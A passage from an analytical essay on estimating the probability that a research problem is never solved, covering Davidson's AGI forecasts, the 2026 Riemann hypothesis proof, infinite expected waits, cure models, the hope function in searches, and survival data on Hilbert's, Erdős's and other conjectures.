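The formula does leave something out. It uses only the fact that nobody has solved the problem, but if the problem is still open, nobody has shown it to be impossible either. If R(n) is the chance that a problem with no solution is still open after n years, the probability of "never" for an open problem becomes

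m_n = m0 R(n) / (m0 R(n) + (1 − m0) S(n))

For the medieval alchemists, R(n) was close to 1, because nobody then could have shown that furnaces and chemicals would never turn lead into gold. In the example where a problem closed at a rate of 2% a year, half the time with a solution and half the time without, R(n) and S(n) were equal, so the probability of "never" stays at 50% however long the problem remains open. Most conjectures probably lie between these cases, because a single counterexample may refute a false one, and someone has a fair chance of finding it.

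### Davidson's test on AGI

In 2021 Davidson applied the simpler formula to AGI. Counting from 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop launched AI as a field, gives 64 failed years by the end of 2020. Davidson set m0 to 20% and tried seven first-trial probabilities for the solvable case.

| First-trial probability | m after 64 failed years | AGI by 2036 if m0 = 20% | AGI by 2036 if m0 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
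| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/200 | 25% | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

The forecasts are out of date. Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems could do, and many forecasters who take that into account now expect AGI within a few years. The table is still the clearest worked example of how m changes as failures accumulate. For a first-trial probability of 1/100, S(64) is 99/163, or 0.607, and m is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.607), or 29%.

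With m0 at 20%, the forecast rises and then falls as the first-trial probability goes up. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/10 lowers the forecast of AGI by 2036 from 7.9% to 5.9%. If AGI is possible, the more hopeful forecaster, who starts at 1/10, gives it an 18% chance by 2036 instead of 12%. But that forecaster also expected AGI long before 2020. If AGI is possible, the chance of 64 straight failures is only 12% at 1/10, compared with 43% at 1/50, so the failures shift far more weight to "never". The probability that AGI is possible is then 33% instead of 63%, which more than offsets the rise from 12% to 18%.

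Being still more hopeful can't rescue the forecast, because the solvable-case chance has a ceiling. However high the first-trial probability, after 64 failures the chance of success in the next 16 years stays below 16/80, or 20%, which is Gott's answer. Meanwhile m keeps climbing towards 100%. Putting S(n) = b/(b+n) into the updating formula gives the chance of a solution in the next t years as

(1 − m0) b t / ((b + m0 n)(b + n + t))

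This chance is largest when b is the square root of m0 × n × (n + t). With Davidson's numbers, b is then exactly 32, which gives a first-trial probability of 1/33. Anyone who began with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and used a prior from this family could therefore have given AGI by 2036 a chance of at most 8.2%.

Laplace's rule lies far past the peak. With a first-trial probability of 1/2, S(64) is 1/65, so m is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/65) = 0.2/0.2123, or 94%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is the remaining 5.8% times 16/81, about 1.1%. Davidson has given these two figures as 92% and 1.6%, which is slightly off, but either way, replacing Laplace's 1/2 with a much more pessimistic 1/100 raises the forecast to 6.3%.

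Davidson sees the high values of m as a strong reason to reject first-trial probabilities above 1/20, and a weak reason to reject those above 1/100, because such probabilities would make 64 years of failure implausibly strong evidence that AGI is impossible. That seems a fair way to check a prior if you are surer of how strongly the failures count against AGI being possible than of the first-trial probability. But it risks counting the failures twice, first to choose a prior with a low first-trial probability and then to update it.

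The starting date matters too. Davidson also considers counting from 2000, on the view that earlier computers were too weak for failed attempts to be much evidence. That leaves 20 failed years, which raise m to 45% instead of 67% if the first-trial probability is 1/10.

Davidson also thinks the table may overstate how much assigning some probability to "impossible" lowers the forecast. Some people choose a first-trial probability by asking how likely success is within a century. A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years, but only 20% if a fifth of the probability goes to "impossible". To keep the 25%, they would have to raise the first-trial probability to about 1/220. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 4.0%, only slightly below the 4.2% forecast with no probability on "impossible".

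A forecaster who can't choose between first-trial probabilities can put some weight on each and update the weights after each failure. Davidson tries this without a lump of probability on "never", starting with equal weights on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. After 64 years of failure, the weights are 7%, 36% and 56%. "Never" is one more entry on such a list, under which each failure was certain.

### The Riemann hypothesis

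Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It says that all the zeta function's zeros that matter (points where the function equals zero) lie on a single line. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, more recently with a million-dollar prize on offer (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

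On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement and that the proof is valid. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check that found the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

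One famous problem stayed open for 167 years and did have a solution. Two hypothetical forecasters in 1859 both give "never" a 10% chance. For the solvable case, one uses Laplace's rule and the other uses a first-trial probability of 1/100.

- Under Laplace's rule, S(167) is 1/168. After 167 failed years m is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/168), or 95%, and the chance of a proof in the coming year is about 1 in 3,300.
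- With a first-trial probability of 1/100, S(167) is 99/266. Then m is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.372), or 23%, and the chance of a proof in the coming year is about 1 in 350.

With the figure of 1/170 for notable conjectures, m would have been 18%.

The proof counts against the first forecaster, but one case can't refute a probability of 95%, because people who say 95% should be wrong one time in twenty. The Riemann hypothesis is also an obvious example to pick in late 2026 because somebody has just proved it. The continuum hypothesis would have counted against the other forecaster. Cantor stated it in 1878, and by the time Cohen completed the proof of its independence 85 years later, the first forecaster would have given "never" a probability of 91% and the second 17%.

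A better objection to the 95% is that it came from an implausible prior. Under Laplace's rule, if a proof existed, there was a 50% chance of finding it in the first year and a 99.4% chance of finding it within 167 years. Nobody who knew any mathematics would have believed that in 1859. When no proof appeared, the sensible conclusion was that the prior had been far too optimistic about the speed of research. But the forecaster had considered only two explanations, a quick proof or no proof at all, so as the first became less likely, nearly all the probability moved to the second.

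The remedy is to include a slower explanation from the start. If the first forecaster had split the weight within the solvable case equally between Laplace's rule and a prior with a first-trial probability of 1/100, S(167) would have been 0.189, the average of the two survival probabilities, and m would have been 37%. Giving the slower prior only a tenth of the weight would still have lowered m from 95% to 72%. A very high m that comes from elapsed time alone is a reason to doubt the assumptions about the solvable case before giving up on the problem.

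Failed attempts to refute the hypothesis would also have helped. A single zero off the critical line would disprove it, and computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding one. If you think a false or unprovable Riemann hypothesis had only an even chance of staying open this long, R(167) is one half, and the second forecaster's 23% falls to 13%.

Forecasters who knew far more than the problem's age also expected a longer wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus put the solution at about 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Some forecasters rarely revise their entries, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Mowshowitz also shows a forecast from Claude that put the chance of success within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Estimates from elapsed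 time alone are similar. Gott's rule gives 0.07% for 40 days after 167 years, and a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 0.04%.

All of these rules assume that the yearly chance of success falls gradually as failures accumulate. For the Riemann hypothesis it rose sharply, because mathematicians had a new tool. Their earlier failures were evidence about what people could do without it. A forecaster who noticed the change could have kept m at 23%, since a new tool can't prove something unprovable, but restarted the count of years for the solvable case. The chance of a proof in the next year would then have been 0.8% instead of 0.3%, which is still very low for something that was about to happen. To do much better, a forecaster would have had to look at what AI systems had proved in the preceding months.

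## What happens to the expected time to a solution?

The expected time to a solution is infinite for any problem whose probability m of never being solved is above zero. For example, a forecaster who still gave the Riemann hypothesis a 23% chance of never being proved could have stated the chance of a proof within a year or a century, but the average wait would have been infinite.

The mean wait is the sum of each possible wait multiplied by its probability. Suppose a problem has a 99% chance of being solved in exactly ten years and a 1% chance of never being solved. If you replace "never" with 5 billion years, roughly the time the sun has left, the mean wait is about 50 million years. Replacing it with a longer time gives a longer mean, without limit, so the actual mean is infinite.

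You can also find the mean by adding up the probabilities that the problem is still open after 0, 1, 2, 3 years and so on, because each year that starts with the problem open adds one year to the wait. If m is 1%, every term is at least 0.01. A thousand terms add up to at least 10 years and a million to at least 10,000, so the sum grows without limit.

Statisticians sometimes call such a distribution "improper" because the probabilities of all the finite waits add up to less than one. *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) argues that this is only a matter of terminology. If infinity counts as a possible wait with its own probability, the total is one. The paper's example is a formula that Joseph Berkson and Robert Gage published in 1952 for cancer patients, some of whom are cured. Such models are now called *cure models*. A forecast that includes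 "never" is valid, but its mean is infinite and therefore useless as a summary.

### Infinite means without impossibility

An infinite mean doesn't imply that a problem may be impossible, because several of the standard rules give an infinite mean even though they set m to zero.

If the hazard rate is constant and known, the mean wait is finite and equals one divided by the hazard. A hazard of 2% a year gives a mean wait of 50 years. The mean remaining wait stays at 50 years however long the problem goes unsolved, because further failures don't change a hazard you already know. Caves gives a baseball example in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won the World Series since 1908. If all 30 major-league clubs have the same chance every year, the Cubs' mean wait is 30 years, and they have a 3.5% chance of going another 99 years without a title. Gott's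 rule gives them a 50% chance of going another 99 years without one and an infinite mean wait. Nobody thought a Cubs title was impossible, and they won one in 2016.

Laplace's rule also gives an infinite mean. For a 50-year-old problem, the probabilities that it is still open after 0, 1, 2, ... years are 51/51, 51/52, 51/53, .... These fall towards zero so slowly that their sum is infinite.

Lindy's law has two versions, which give different expected times to a solution. If the *median* remaining life always equals the present age, as Gott's rule implies, the mean is infinite (Ord 2023, *The Lindy Effect*). Benoît Mandelbrot's version sets the *mean* remaining life equal to the present age. The chance that a 50-year-old problem stays open for another t years is then the square of the chance under Gott's rule, or (50/(50+t))². This gives a mean further wait of 50 years and a median of 21.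 The chance of a solution within ten years is 31%, compared with 17% under Gott's rule.

In Davidson's priors, the number of virtual successes determines whether the mean wait is finite. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the mean wait from the start is infinite with one virtual success and 99 years with two. Yet the two forecasts are very similar over any period that matters to people now alive. Their medians are 49 and 41 years, and their chances of success in the first ten years are 17% and 18%.

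The infinite mean comes from a tiny part of the prior, where the yearly chance of success is very close to zero. With one virtual success, the prior gives a probability of about 0.005% to a yearly chance below one in a million. If you rule out those values, the mean falls to about 460 years, while the median stays at 49. Ord warns that means like this depend entirely on durations far longer than any observed, and considers the median much safer.

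The difference between a slow problem and an impossible one does show up if you cap the wait. The table gives the mean when every wait longer than the cap counts as equal to the cap.

| Cap on the wait | Constant hazard of 1% | Laplace's rule after 50 failed years | Laplace's rule after 50 failed years, with m = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 100 years | 155 years | 163 years |
| 1 million years | 100 years | 505 years | 10,500 years |
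| 1 billion years | 100 years | 857 years | 10 million years |

Under Laplace's rule, making the cap a thousand times longer adds about 350 years to the mean. If m is 1%, the same change multiplies the mean by about a thousand once the cap is already long enough.

Medical statisticians often use capped means, because studies end before every patient has died. *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations* (Dobler and Musta, 2023) shows that the choice of cap can decide which treatment looks better. In its example, treatment A cures 20% of patients, and the rest live for 24 months on average. Treatment B cures nobody, but patients live for 60 months on average. With a cap of 120 months, the mean for A is 43.2 months, which is 16.8 months less than for B. Raising the cap to 240 months raises the mean for A to 67.2 months, which is 7.2 months more than for B.

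Dobler and Musta recommend reporting the share of patients cured separately from the mean survival time of the others. For a research problem, that means reporting m separately from a summary of the time to a solution if the problem is solvable. They can use a mean because they assume that the event happens to uncured patients within some time limit, which in cancer studies might be five or ten years. Research has no such limit, and the mean may be infinite even if the problem is solvable, so a forecaster should give the median for that case.

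### A problem that has been open for 25 years

Suppose people have worked on a problem for 25 years without solving it. Four forecasters all use a first-trial probability of 1/50 and one virtual success for the case where the problem is solvable. They disagree only about m0.

In the solvable case, the chance of 25 failures in a row is 49/74, or 66%, and the chance that the problem stays open for another t years is 74/(74+t). The chance of a solution within ten years is therefore 10/84, or 11.9%, in that case. The updating formula gives the present value of m for each m0, and multiplying the 11.9% by 1 − m gives the overall chance of a solution within ten years.

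| m0 | m after 25 failed years | Chance of a solution within 10 years | Years until the chance reaches 25% | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.9% | 25 | 74 years |
| 10% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 31 | 104 years |
| 30% | 39.3% | 7.2% | 52 | 346 years |
| 50% | 60.2% | 4.7% | 125 | none |

Raising m0 from zero to 30% lowers the ten-year chance of a solution by about two-fifths but makes the median wait nearly five times as long. At an m0 of 50%, the ten-year chance is still 4.7%, but there is no median wait. The median is the time by which the chance of a solution reaches one half, which never happens if m is one half or more.

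The median moves so much because the whole 50% chance of a solution has to come from the solvable case. With an m0 of 30%, the solvable case now has a probability of 60.7%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance of a solution if the problem is solvable has to reach 82%, since 82% of 60.7% is 50%. Reaching 82% takes 346 years, compared with 74 years for 50%, because the hazard falls with every failure. With a constant hazard, 82% would take only two and a half times as long as 50%.

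For this family of priors, the median further wait is (b+n)/(1 − 2m), where n is the number of failed years, b is 49 in this example, and m is the probability of "never" after those n years. As m rises from zero to one half, the factor 1 − m in the ten-year forecast only halves, while 1 − 2m falls to zero and the median goes to infinity. Near that point, the median is very sensitive to m0. An m0 of 39% gives a median of about 4,200 years and an m0 of 40% gives no finite median, though the ten-year chance of a solution falls only from 6.1% to 5.9%. Nobody can judge m0 to within a percentage point, so a median of thousands of years mostly means that m is close to one half.

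When something has a chance of lasting for ever, the mean becomes infinite, but the median is still finite if that chance is below one half. Ord says that both become infinite, which isn't always true of the median. If m0 is above zero, continued failure eventually pushes m past one half, and the median then becomes infinite too. In this example, that happens after 392 failed years for the forecaster with an m0 of 10%.

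An earlier percentile can exist even when the median does not. The forecaster who has no median can still say that the chance of a solution reaches 25% in about 125 years. If you can give only one summary, the probability of a solution by a fixed date is best, because it always exists. If you can give two, m and the median time if the problem is solvable let readers work out the rest of the forecast, provided they know the shape of the prior.

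The hazard rate needs the same correction as the ten-year chance. If the problem is solvable, the chance of a solution next year is 1/75, or 1.33%. Multiplying this by 1 − m gives an overall hazard of 1.14% for the forecaster with an m0 of 10% and 0.53% for the one with an m0 of 50%. Each further year of failure reduces the overall hazard by lowering the solvable-case hazard and raising m. By year 200, the solvable-case hazard is 0.40%, and the forecaster who started at 10% has an m of 36% and an overall hazard of 0.26%.

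### The letter in the desk

Under all the rules so far, a failure lowers both the chance of eventual success and the chance of success on the next try. Sometimes, though, the two move in opposite directions. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) gives the example of a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that your assistant put it in one of your desk's eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20% chance that it is somewhere else. You search four drawers and don't find it.

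Suppose the desk has ten drawers, two of them locked, and the letter is equally likely to be in any of the ten. After four empty drawers, six are left, and you can open four of them. The chance that the letter is in a drawer you can open has fallen from 8/10 (80%) to 4/6 (67%), while the chance that it is in the very next drawer has risen from 1/10 (10%) to 1/6 (17%). After seven empty drawers, both chances are one in three.

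Falk and colleagues call these two chances the long-term and the short-term hope. If a desk has n drawers and contains the letter with starting probability L, then after i empty drawers the long-term hope is L(n − i)/(n − Li) and the short-term hope is L/(n − Li). The never-solved probability, m, is the chance that the letter isn't in the desk, and it rises from 20% to 33% after four empty drawers. The hazard in the solvable case rises from 1/8 to 1/4 because fewer drawers are left. The overall hazard also rises, because the hazard in the solvable case rises proportionally faster than 1 − m falls.

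The median wait also behaves oddly. At the start, you must open five drawers to have an even chance of finding the letter. After four empty drawers, you need to open only three more. After seven, there is no median because the chance of ever finding the letter is below one half, even though the next drawer is more likely to contain it than any earlier drawer was just before you opened it.

Another of Falk and colleagues' examples comes from Arthur Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. A thief smashes five without finding it, then Holmes smashes the last one and finds the pearl. Holmes has set m0 to zero, so after five empty busts he is certain that the pearl is in the sixth. A detective who initially saw only a 50% chance that one of the busts contained a pearl would have given the last bust one chance in seven.

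Research resembles this kind of search when people can list all the candidates in advance and rule them out one at a time. The search for the Higgs boson was a fairly good example. The theory did not predict the particle's mass, so physicists excluded one range of masses after another. By the end of 2011 they had ruled out most of the plausible values outside a window from about 115 to 130 GeV (a unit of particle mass), and in July 2012 they announced a particle at about 125. If that window had also been empty, many would have concluded that the standard Higgs boson did not exist. Clement Lam and colleagues did run out of candidates in 1989, when their computer finished checking every possible way to build a certain geometry with 111 points and 111 lines and found none that worked, which proved that the geometry was impossible.

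In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, the economists Benkert and Letina (2024) model a researcher who chooses among many projects, only one of which can potentially succeed. In their model, the innovation has a positive probability of never coming, but a researcher who finds the search worth starting should never give up.

Most hard problems, unlike the desk, have no complete list of places to look. When an approach to an open conjecture fails, the number left to try doesn't noticeably shrink. Falk and colleagues describe a similar search, in which an absent-minded person forgets which drawers are empty and keeps picking one at random. After four failures, the long-term hope has fallen to 70% and the short-term hope to 8.8%. Both also fall under an elapsed-time prior.

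They also suggest allowing for a careless search, which may be closer to real research, since people can try the right approach and still miss the solution. Suppose you have only an even chance of noticing the letter when you open the drawer it is in. The chance of finding it in the next drawer starts at 5% and rises to 7.7% by the eighth drawer. If you don't find it there, the chance drops to 4.2%, because you now have to search the same drawers again. Similarly, the chance of solving a research problem soon may rise while people work through the obvious ideas, then fall sharply when they run out. An elapsed-time prior would not capture the rise or the sharp fall.

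People find these calculations hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 American students two problems, one about the desk and one about a late bus that might have stopped running. One asked for the long-term hope and the other for the short-term hope. Only 12 students saw that the long-term hope falls while the short-term hope rises, and none gave a correct set of numbers. In 66% of the answers, the student kept one of the probabilities fixed. Some said that the chance of the letter being in the desk stayed at 80% whatever happened. Others gave every drawer a 10% chance, however many were already empty.

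Drawing the two locked drawers helped a new group of 54 students, a third of whom solved the desk problem. In a later survey of 109 students, 44% got the long-term hope right and 67% the short-term hope. No student in either group went on to solve the bus problem, which has the same mathematics. Falk and colleagues suspect that statistics courses are partly to blame, because students learn that past coin tosses don't affect the next one and then apply this to searches, where past failures do matter.

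Students aren't professional forecasters, but both errors are easy to make when forecasting research. A forecaster who has said for 30 years that there's a 20% chance a problem is impossible has kept the long-term hope fixed. Saying every year that the problem has a 2% chance of being solved that year keeps the short-term hope fixed instead. That is right only if m is zero and the hazard is constant and known.

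### Forecasts that assume success

Surveys often avoid an infinite or missing average by asking people to assume that the problem will be solved and then say when. The resulting date looks sensible, but it no longer depends on m. In the 25-year example, all four forecasters would report a median of 74 years under this assumption, including the one who thinks the problem is probably unsolvable.

Assuming success by a deadline hides even more, because it also leaves out late solutions. If the same four forecasters assume that someone solves the problem within 75 years, they all report a median of 25 years, even though they give that assumption probabilities of 50%, 43%, 31% and 20%.

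For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. If it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

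The Forecasting Research Institute states the condition clearly in its text, but its heading leaves the condition out and simply gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast. A reader could easily take this to mean a 50% chance by 2050. If one person held all the experts' median views, the chance by 2050 would be 80% of 50%, or 40%. It would be 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and would reach 50% in about 2057. (This is only a rough guide, because the expert with the median probability need not be the one with the median date.)

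The seven-year correction is small and probably matters less than the survey's age, since the panel answered before AI systems refuted the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures and proved the Riemann hypothesis. The correction is small because the panel gave AGI this century a high chance, 80%. If it had given a 30% chance, it could have reported the same median year of 2050, but the overall chance of AGI by 2050 would have been 15% and would have stayed below 50% for the rest of the century.

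The remaining 20% includes worlds where AGI arrives after 2100, worlds where it exists but most of the panel don't agree that it does, and worlds where nobody ever builds it. It therefore isn't an estimate of m either. The Forecasting Research Institute would have to ask the panel separately how likely "never" is.

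## How many problems are never solved?

A forecaster choosing m0 would like to know what share of past problems will never be solved. Nobody can count them directly, because a problem that is open today may be solved next year. The best records come from mathematics, where people usually know who posed a problem, when they posed it, and who settled it.

### How long conjectures last

In December 2010, *New Scientist* gave even odds that somebody would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The magazine based its estimate on how long mathematicians took to solve 18 famous problems. Readers objected that you can't learn how long problems stay open from a sample that leaves out the unsolved ones.

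Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia. By January 2012, mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 of them, and 84 were still open. A constant hazard rate of 1% a year fitted the data reasonably well. That rate implies a mean wait of 100 years and a median of 69.

Hisano and Sornette don't put much trust in this result. They also tried lognormal, inverse Gaussian and Burr distributions and found no significant difference in fit. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to world population growth, and the number of mathematicians probably grew at least as fast. The waiting times therefore depend on how many mathematicians there are as well as on how difficult the problems are. Wikipedia also seems to lack many conjectures that stayed open for between a few years and a few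 decades, since people rarely record a conjecture that was resolved quickly.

A 2012 forecast gave P versus NP a 41% chance of being solved by 2024. The problem was still unsolved that year. A hazard of 1% a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem. But 41 of those years had already passed by 2012, and the same hazard gives only 11% for the remaining 12.

The research group AI Impacts collected its own set of conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated it in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that half of them were resolved within about 117 years. This is equivalent to a constant hazard of 1 in 169 per year, the source of Davidson's figure of 1/170 for notable conjectures.

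AI Impacts used a Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard way to draw a survival curve when some cases are still open. At each age when somebody resolved a conjecture, you calculate what share of the conjectures known to have lasted that long survived. Multiplying these shares together gives the curve. The AI Impacts curve reaches zero at 750 years because the longest wait in the data ended in a resolution, which always brings a Kaplan–Meier curve to zero. A single old conjecture can therefore make it look as if every conjecture is eventually resolved.

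A constant hazard also conflicts with Gott's rule once a conjecture is old enough. Gott's rule gives any problem a 75% chance of lasting at least another third of its present age. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, calculates that a constant hazard of 1% a year gives almost exactly the same answer for an 87-year-old problem, a 75% chance of lasting another 29 years. For a 300-year-old conjecture, Gott's rule still gives a 75% chance of lasting another century, but the constant hazard gives 37%.

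If m0 is 10%, 300 years of failure raise m to 69% with a constant hazard of 1%, but only to 31% if the hazard starts at 1% and falls as in Davidson's prior. Few conjectures are old enough to show whether the hazard is constant or falls this way.

In *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, Sempere set up a test of the rule in advance. The dataset, *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (2022), lists open problems from Wikipedia as of 1 November 2022. Sempere applied Laplace's rule to the ages of 206 of them and simulated how many would be solved. The 90% intervals were 6 to 16 within three years, 11 to 24 within five, and 23 to 40 within ten.

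The three years ended around the end of 2025, but Sempere does not appear to have published the result. It would be weak evidence about how many conjectures will never be resolved. The middle of the three-year interval is 11 conjectures. If mathematicians could never resolve a fifth of the list, you would expect them to resolve about 9, which is well inside the interval. If they could never resolve two-fifths, you would expect between 6 and 7, which is still inside. The five-year count will have a different problem, because it will include what AI systems did in 2026. If more than 24 conjectures are resolved, the most likely reason will be a new tool that works on many problems at once, which the simulation did not allow for because it treated the conjectures as independent.

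### Why a long tail looks like "never"

None of these studies fitted a curve that levels off above zero. Medical statisticians have done so with cure models since 1949, when J. W. Boag estimated the share of cancer patients cured along with the survival times of the rest. Berkson and Gage's model of 1952 is a simpler version. In a cure model for research problems, the share still open after t years is

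m0 + (1 − m0) S(t)

where S(t) is the survival function in the solvable case. As t grows, S(t) goes to zero and the curve flattens out at m0. If you can see the flat part, or *plateau*, you can read off m0 from its height.

In the 1990s the statisticians Ross Maller and Xian Zhou established that the height of the curve at its right-hand end estimates the cured share only if the study follows some patients for longer than any uncured patient could go before relapsing. In practice, you look for a long flat stretch at the end of the curve, where many patients are still under observation and none relapse. Doctors can often say how long the follow-up must be, but nobody can say this for mathematics. The honeycomb conjecture, that a hexagonal grid divides a plane into cells of equal area with the least total perimeter, was on record by 36 BC, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999.

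Suppose that in one world mathematicians resolve every conjecture eventually, with a hazard that starts near 1% and falls with failure, so that S(t) is 100/(100 + t). In another world they never resolve a quarter of all conjectures, and the rest fall at a constant 1.1% a year. The share still open would look like this:

| Years since posed | Every conjecture resolved eventually | A quarter never resolved |
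|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 200 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 300 | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 25.0% |

For the first 200 years the two curves are never much more than two percentage points apart. With 144 conjectures, chance would typically shift an estimate by about four points. The curves begin to separate after 300 years, but hardly any conjectures are that old. If the number of new conjectures each year grows by 2% annually, about 14% of all conjectures are more than a century old and about 2% are more than two centuries old. Famous old problems are over-represented on Wikipedia, so the shares there are somewhat higher, but still far too low to show which curve is right.

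In 1986 Vernon Farewell warned medical statisticians to use a cure model only if they have good reason, apart from the shape of the curve, to believe that a cured group exists. We have good reason in the case of research problems, because some have been proved impossible to solve. These proofs justify setting m0 above zero, but they don't determine how far above.

Growth in the number of mathematicians could hide a plateau that would otherwise be visible. Suppose that over a century the hazard for solvable conjectures doubles because twice as many people work on them, while the solvable share of open conjectures halves because solved ones leave the list. These changes cancel, so the overall hazard stays constant. The constant 1% hazard that Hisano and Sornette found is therefore compatible with a large share of conjectures never being resolved.

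People also remember some conjectures better than others. Bergal suggests that an old conjecture is more likely to be remembered if somebody solved it. If so, the lists are missing old problems that everyone gave up on, which count towards m. But especially hard conjectures may be more famous, and the lists are missing many that were solved within a few years, which makes the typical problem look harder than it is. It's not clear which effect is larger.

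Both studies count a disproof as the end of the wait, so even with perfect records of waiting times, a plateau in their data would show only the share of conjectures that stay open for ever. For someone who wants a proof, m also includes the conjectures that are disproved.

### Hilbert's list and Erdős's problems

It's better to take a list of problems from one source and see what happened to each, because a problem on the list still counts after people lose interest in it.

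The Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) gives the status of Hilbert's 23 problems as of June. It classes seven as resolved, five as resolved in some cases, three as unresolved, one as too vague to resolve and the other seven as "complicated". The eighth problem was one of the three unresolved. A computer-checked proof settled its best-known part, the Riemann hypothesis, in November, but the problem also contains other questions about primes.

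Four of the 23 turned out to have no solution of the kind Hilbert asked for:

- The algorithm he wanted in the tenth problem does not exist.
- The continuum hypothesis, his first problem, is independent of the standard axioms.
- The fourteenth problem was to show that a broad class of algebraic systems can always be built from finitely many pieces. Masayoshi Nagata found a counterexample in 1959.
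- The twenty-first was to show that certain differential equations always exist. Josip Plemelj published a solution in 1908, and mathematicians accepted it until Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in 1990.

Four out of 23 is 17%. Hilbert's second problem, to prove that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction, could be a fifth. Gödel showed that these axioms can't be used to prove their own consistency, but mathematicians disagree about whether that settles what Hilbert asked. Including it would raise the share to 22%. The third problem doesn't count as a failure, because Hilbert asked for a counterexample to a claim about cutting up solids and Max Dehn found one.

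With only 23 problems, the statistical margin of error around 17% runs from about 7% to 37%. The list is also an unusual sample, because Hilbert picked problems he thought would be fruitful, and some of them, such as the "further development" of the calculus of variations, have no end point.

Paul Erdős's problems are a much larger sample. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects them, and he and Terence Tao maintain a database of their status. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) charts the database as it stood on 17 October 2026, when 576 of the 1,221 problems had been resolved. Of those, 336 were proved and 139 disproved. The other 101 were "otherwise solved", presumably because they did not ask a yes-or-no question.

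Disproofs make up 29% of the 475 problems that ended in a proof or a disproof. Many of Erdős's problems are questions ("Is it true that ...?"), so a disproof answers them too.

Independence is much rarer. The database lists three problems as independent of the standard axioms. Mathematicians have shown that three more can't be proved from these axioms, though a disproof may exist, and that another six can't be disproved, though a proof may exist. Even if all 12 are independent, they make up only 1% of the list.

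| Known outcome | Hilbert's 23 problems | Erdős's 1,221 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Shown false | 2 (9%) | 139 (11%) |
| Shown independent | 1 (4%) | 3 (0.2%) |
| Method shown impossible | 1 (4%) | not listed separately |

All these percentages are minimums, because some of the problems that are still open will add to them. Mathematicians may yet show that many of the 645 unresolved Erdős problems are independent, though independence is itself hard to prove. Most known independent statements are about infinite sets, so independence is probably less likely for Erdős's many questions about finite arrangements of points, numbers and networks.

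Eight of the unresolved problems are "decidable", which means that a finite computation would settle them. In a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Huschenbeth (2026) suggests that the computation for one of them may be "galactic", far too large for anyone to carry out. Such a problem can't be independent, but it could easily stay open for ever. According to the website, a problem listed as open is only one that Bloom currently believes to be open. Somebody may have solved it in a paper that nobody has connected with Erdős.

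### Experts on P versus NP

You can also ask the people who work on a problem whether anyone will ever solve it. The computer scientist William Gasarch has done this three times for P versus NP, first in *The P=?NP Poll* (2002) and most recently in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019).

| Poll | People who replied | "Never" resolved | "Independent" | Resolved before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
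| 2002 | 100 | 5% | 4% | 62% |
| 2012 | 152 | 3% | 3% | 53% |
| 2019 | 124 | 9% | 0% | 66% |

The "never" column comes from a question about when the problem will be resolved and the "independent" column from one about whether P equals NP, so they measure different beliefs. Stephen Fenner, who answered "never" in 2002, did not expect independence but thought that many simple statements have proofs too long for anyone to find. William Hoza also answered "never" in 2019, but hoped that someone would eventually prove that there is no proof.

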